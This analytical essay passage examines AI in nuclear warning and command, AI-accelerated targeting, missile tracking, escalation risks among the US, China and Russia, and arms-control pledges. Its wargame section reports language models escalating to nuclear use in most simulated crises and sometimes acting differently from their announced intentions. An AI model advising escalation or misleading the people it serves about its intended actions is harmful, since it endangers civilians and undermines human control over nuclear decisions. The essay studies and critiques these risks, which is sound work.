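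In a case with much higher stakes, during the war with Iran in spring 2026, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) relied on unnamed sources. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had generated the report with a language model, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Officials found the error shortly before the operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

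Biddle's headline overstates the incident, since boarding a ship would not necessarily have led to war. But the incident is close to what Shanahan feared, because the false claim reached commanders as ordinary intelligence, with no connection to the nuclear warning system. Preparing the operation took long enough for someone to find the mistake, whereas a president answering a missile warning would have a few minutes.

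### More time, or more to read

AI can give the president more time to decide only by shortening the steps between detecting a missile and calling the president. Suppose software cuts assessment from four minutes to one. That gives the president three more minutes. If officers use those minutes to check the software, the warning may be more reliable but the president gains no time, so the same minutes can't be promised for both the decision and proper human review.

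Scharre raised a related problem at CSIS. A president who receives an algorithm's prediction also has to spend time deciding whether to believe it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis and worsen their existing blind spots. A tool that removes information from the president's screen might therefore be useful, but someone would have to be accountable for what it left out.

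Correll expects AI to help more at an earlier stage, by flagging signs of change long before an analyst would spot them and giving intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders. Days or weeks of notice would be far more useful than a few saved minutes, and people would have time to look for other evidence. This use is uncomfortably close to the attack prediction that Scharre rejected. A sensible compromise is to treat each flag as a reason for analysts to investigate, and never as a warning in itself.

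Adversaries may also offset any time AI saves. In Breaking Defense's *No such thing as a regional conflict anymore, STRATCOM chief says* (2026), Correll warned that they could use advanced AI for cyber operations, disinformation or targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines".

### Proposed safeguards

The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), an account of expert workshops, found no known, agreed American guidance or metrics for deciding where AI belongs in nuclear command. There is also no agreed way to compare AI with changes to other technology or to doctrine that might work as well or better. That comparison deserves more attention. For example, a doctrine of waiting out a first strike and retaliating from submarines would give a president far more time than any software could.

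Scharre would have designers start by asking how much damage a failure could do before a person has time to step in, and then limit that damage with safeguards that need not involve AI. He also thought that AI whose inner workings people could understand would be "an absolute gamechanger", but he distinguished this from a chatbot that explains itself. A chatbot can give a plausible reason for its answer that has little to do with how it produced the answer, and an officer in a hurry may find that reason reassuring.

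Chris Adams of Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, told a podcast that the Pentagon should introduce new systems step by step, like a child on playground rings who grabs the next ring before letting go of the last. For warning software, that would mean running the new model beside the old system for years and recording where they disagree. This would reveal a lot about false alarms in peacetime but very little about how the model performs under attack.

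The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out a fail-safe review that takes AI into account. In such a review, a government searches its own nuclear forces and command systems for ways an accident, a false warning or an unauthorised act could lead to nuclear use, and then tries to eliminate them. A review is easier to start than a treaty because no government has to trust another's inspectors.

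Reviewers of warning software could give the model inputs like the 1979 training tape and the 1983 sunlight that caused false alarms, and measure how often it makes the same mistake on satellite and radar data. They should also trace the intelligence that reaches the president from outside the nuclear system, or they would miss an error like the one about the Chinese ship.

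## Escalation risks among the United States, China and Russia

A fail-safe review covers one country's forces, but the risk of nuclear war also depends on what rivals believe about each other's forces. Strategists call this subject strategic stability.

Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability means that no leader in a confrontation has a strong reason to use nuclear weapons first. Arms-race stability means that no government has a strong reason to build more of them. A step that improves crisis stability can harm arms-race stability. If China builds hundreds more missile silos, a first strike becomes less tempting because an attacker is less likely to destroy them all, but the United States may respond by deploying more warheads.

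Only one of the four relevant Defense One articles discusses AI. That March 2026 article, about Claude at Central Command, mentions nuclear weapons only in an aside about Cold War doctrine. The other three give background on nuclear weapons and do not mention AI: a 2016 commentary on China's alert levels, a 2024 news story about Russia's refusal to hold arms-control talks, and a 2025 commentary on the size of China's arsenal.

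### Faster conventional war

The argument about speed is that AI lets a military find and strike conventional targets faster, so the country under attack loses forces faster and has to react faster. Its leaders then have less time to find out what is happening, negotiate or call a halt, which makes them more likely to use nuclear weapons out of panic or error.

There is good evidence that AI speeds up targeting. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that generates targets, matches them with weapons and assesses the damage. Claude appears to be an add-on that helps operators use Maven's other parts, and it doesn't directly recommend targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI lets planners do hours or days of work in seconds. American forces hit 1,000 targets in Iran in the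 first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

One of the missiles killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the building used to belong to the military base next door and had been fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One's article concludes that targeting had become too fast for people to verify. That may be right, but the agency had roughly ten years to correct its records, and planners working slowly could have made the same mistake with the same data.

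The later steps of the argument are weaker. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the campaign is little evidence of how China or Russia would react to a similar one. Fast strikes force a leader to make a fast nuclear decision only if they threaten the missiles, submarines or communications that the country needs to retaliate. Otherwise the leader can wait, because the country could still retaliate a week later.

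Speed could even reduce the risk of escalation if a short war ended before anyone considered nuclear weapons, or if planners used the time saved to check targets. But Cooper described the Iran campaign as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which suggests that commanders used much of their new capacity to hit more targets rather than to check them.

### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

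A country with a second-strike capability can wait in a crisis because enough of its submarines and truck-mounted missiles would survive an attack to retaliate. AI might find them by combining faint traces in satellite images, radar and sonar. If an enemy could then destroy nearly all of them at once, waiting would become dangerous. A country that believed the enemy could find its missiles, even wrongly, might put them on higher alert, build more, or fire them in a crisis before losing them.

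Defense One's *China's Military Wants to Put Its Nukes on a Hair Trigger* (2016) describes this fear among Chinese strategists without mentioning AI. They doubted that mobile missiles were still safe from American surveillance and worried that a first strike, even a conventional one, could disarm China's force of about 150 nuclear missiles. They also feared that American missile defences might stop the few that survived. They therefore wanted to be able to launch as soon as China confirmed an incoming nuclear attack. They considered this a second strike, but a false warning could lead China to strike first.

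The commentary reported what the strategists wanted but did not claim that President Xi Jinping had agreed. The Union of Concerned Scientists had given a similar warning. Kulacki (2017) explained in *Chinese Military Strategy* that this warning was based on *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese military text. Cunningham (2020) found that when China's leaders had to choose between strict control of the missile force and the force's ability to survive an attack, they chose control. This is some reason to doubt that fear of American tracking would lead them to hand launch authority to junior officers or machines.

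The tracking would have to be extremely good. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same, independent chance of finding each one and destroys every launcher it finds.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | Practically zero |
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |

Even an attacker that finds 95% of an enemy's 100 launchers should expect about five missiles in return, which could destroy five cities. If each launcher has an independent 95% chance of being found, the chance that none survives is 0.6%. But the chances may be linked. If the attacker's AI finds all 100 launchers on 95% of days and none on the other days, because the owner's camouflage defeats it, it still finds 95% on average, but the chance that none survives is 95%. Neither side would know which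 case applied, because nobody can test such a system against an enemy's real forces in wartime.

Owners of mobile launchers can respond with decoys, more frequent movement and their own AI, which could help them work out what an enemy's satellites can spot. It is harder to judge whether submarines will stay hidden, and McGuire doubts that anyone can count on it. Scharre considers finding mobile launchers a suitable job for computer vision, but more reliable software also gives China and Russia more reason to fear it.

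It is less clear whether such fears drive arms racing. In Defense One's *How big will China's nuclear arsenal get?* (2025), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security described three levels China might build to. It could stop at up to 1,000 warheads, which would give it a stalemate with the United States in Asia. It could seek parity, either with the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed or with the full American stockpile of 3,700. Or it could try to surpass every other country. Stokes calculated that China, which had 600 warheads, would reach 3,700 in 2056 if it kept adding about 100 a year.

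That pace now looks too fast. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, and reports the Pentagon's finding that the total stayed in the low 600s through 2024. China is also making more of its force ready to fire. The Federation of American Scientists cites a Pentagon assessment that China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 silos in three new fields. Like American silo-based missiles, these depend on their numbers or on an early launch to survive an attack.

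China's buildup can be explained without AI, since its strategists already had other reasons to want a larger force. Stokes thinks the arms race is accelerating partly because nobody knows where China will stop. AI could make this worse, because Beijing would find it harder to decide how many missiles it needs if it could not estimate how many would survive an attack.

### Attacks on systems with two jobs

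Many satellites, radars and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an enemy would have good reason to attack them in a conventional war. The country that lost them might not know whether the enemy wanted to win the conventional battle or to blind it before a nuclear strike. If it assumed a nuclear strike was coming, it might use nuclear weapons first.

China's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, but it's unclear how that policy would apply if conventional strikes hit its nuclear forces. Testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021) notes that Chinese experts and retired officials have publicly argued that such strikes could justify a nuclear response. Some Chinese contacts suggested that the ambiguity was deliberate. It can also be hard to tell which weapons are nuclear. China has given some of its H-6 bombers a nuclear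 mission with a missile that, according to the Bulletin, might be able to carry a nuclear warhead. An American commander who wanted to destroy H-6s on a runway might not know whether they had a nuclear mission.

This danger is older than military AI, but fast targeting could increase it. Before a campaign, intelligence staff prepare a list of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. The school in Minab became a target because a record was out of date. A record might label a Chinese radar as part of the air defences but omit that it also helps warn of nuclear attack. When planners choose 1,000 targets in a day, they have less chance to catch that omission.

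Software could also help prevent the mistake by checking every proposed target against a list of sites with nuclear roles, but only if intelligence agencies knew about those roles. A country could avoid some of the danger by separating its nuclear and conventional systems, though this would be expensive and would show an enemy which systems matter most. This is the most convincing of the three arguments because it depends only on a larger and faster version of the campaign against Iran, not on a breakthrough in technology.

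### Whether uncertainty makes leaders cautious

Uncertainty about AI could also make a nuclear war less likely. A leader considering a first strike would have to trust that the tracking software had found nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons and would work during the attack, and would also have to worry that the enemy's automated systems might respond in ways nobody had predicted. Given these doubts and the millions of lives at stake, it would be sensible not to attack.

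The argument that uncertainty discourages attack is a good one when the attack would be deliberate and unprovoked. It is less reassuring when a government thinks it is about to be attacked. That government might worry that the enemy's software works and see waiting as the greater gamble. In peacetime, uncertainty also gives both sides a reason to build more weapons as insurance. The Nautilus Institute's *Emerging Technologies in Future PLA Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* reaches a similarly mixed view of China's own command system. Some new technologies could be stabilising by giving Chinese leaders more confidence in the system, but complex and untested ones could increase the risk of miscalculation.

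### Language models in a simulated crisis

There is no record of AI advising leaders in a nuclear crisis, so researchers use games to study how it might behave. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

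On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, described in words, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on population centres. The player who escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that raised them by one to three steps. The opponent saw the result but could not see that it was accidental.

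In the study, 20 of 21 games (95%) reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher. The exception was a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. The 95% figure does not mean that the models chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Players reached all-out nuclear war only three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it. Separately, both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games.

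The 95% may overstate how many games included a nuclear strike. Payne describes the figure as tactical nuclear use, but the scale places two threats of strategic attack above several actual strikes on military targets. A game in which a model threatened cities without firing anything would therefore count toward the 95%.

| Model | Games at or above the limited-strike level | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
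|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. GPT-5.2 reached the limited-strike level in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

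The rules gave players good reasons to escalate. A threat against cities earned its full value in territory only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded nuclear use. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. In one scenario, players read that the side that hesitated "faces total annihilation" and that success required decisive nuclear action. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same conditions, so the setting can't have determined the results. That is a fair defence of the differences between models, but 95% is still not a useful estimate of how often any model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis.

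Payne did not have people play the same game, so the study can't show that the models were more aggressive than humans. But Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined US-China crisis. Real leaders have advisers, allies and a fear of dying. A crisis among the United States, China and Russia could also involve three nuclear powers instead of two.

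The study is more useful as a warning about testing. An official who tried GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have thought it a very restrained adviser. Anyone who buys a model for crisis planning should test it with a deadline and on the losing side, because a leader might need it most under those conditions.

The games also provide a little evidence against the idea that uncertainty brings caution. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time and was hard for its opponents to predict, but it won just four of twelve games against other models. After a model reached the limited-strike level, the other side de-escalated only 14% or 18% of the time (Payne gives both figures). No model chose any of the eight concession options. However, these results may reflect the scoring as much as the models' judgement, because escalation won territory.

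### What Washington, Beijing and Moscow have promised

In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms-control official at the State Department, urged China and Russia to match American, British and French declarations that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. China did so, at least in part, on 16 November, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

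Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting echoed the statement, so it was not only an American interpretation.

The one-sentence statement does not define human control, specify when a decision begins or provide any way to check compliance. It has the same gap as the narrower American pledges on unchecked AI warnings. It also would not slow a conventional campaign, limit missile tracking or protect dual-purpose satellites. Xi probably gave up little by agreeing to it, because Chinese leaders already considered strict control important. Its main value is that American and Chinese officials now have an agreed sentence to build on.

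Russia was not part of the statement, and Washington had no working forum for seeking the same promise from Moscow. Defense One's *Russia rejects US proposal for negotiations on nuclear arms control* (2024) reported that Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov had publicly refused talks the United States had offered the previous September. The talks would have covered New START, its replacement and ways of managing nuclear risks. Vaddi, then at the White House, said that Moscow wanted to link nuclear negotiations to other goals, such as an end to NATO expansion. Russia's refusal was therefore about the war in Ukraine and European security, and is not evidence of its views on AI in nuclear command.

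Vaddi expected Russia to return to negotiations before New START expired. Flatoff and Kimball (2024) pointed out in *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks* that the treaty and its strict verification rules were due to end on 5 February 2026. In February 2023, Russia stopped sending the required notices about the status and movement of its nuclear weapons, and the United States stopped sending its own that June. Without those notices, each side depends more on its own surveillance to know what the other is doing. Better AI analysis of satellite images could replace some of the lost information, but it also makes missile owners nervous.

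In July 2026, more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders, attended a three-day assembly on AI and nuclear war that began at the Vatican's estate in Castel Gandolfo. It ended on 16 July with the signing of a declaration at Rome's City Hall, according to CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI*. Clarke (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that the participants called for a treaty to prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations.

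"Reckless" would be hard to define in a treaty, since no government considers its own plans reckless. The laureates' 2025 declaration in Chicago contained more specific proposals for human control, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*.

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) asks states to lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide, move away from launching on warning and prevent cyber operations against nuclear command systems. These are the declaration's better proposals, and none of them depends on a definition of AI. A government could take the first three steps alone, and each would make a software error less dangerous. A ban on cyber operations would need cooperation and would be about as hard to verify as a promise about AI, because spying on a command network may look exactly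 like preparing to disable it.
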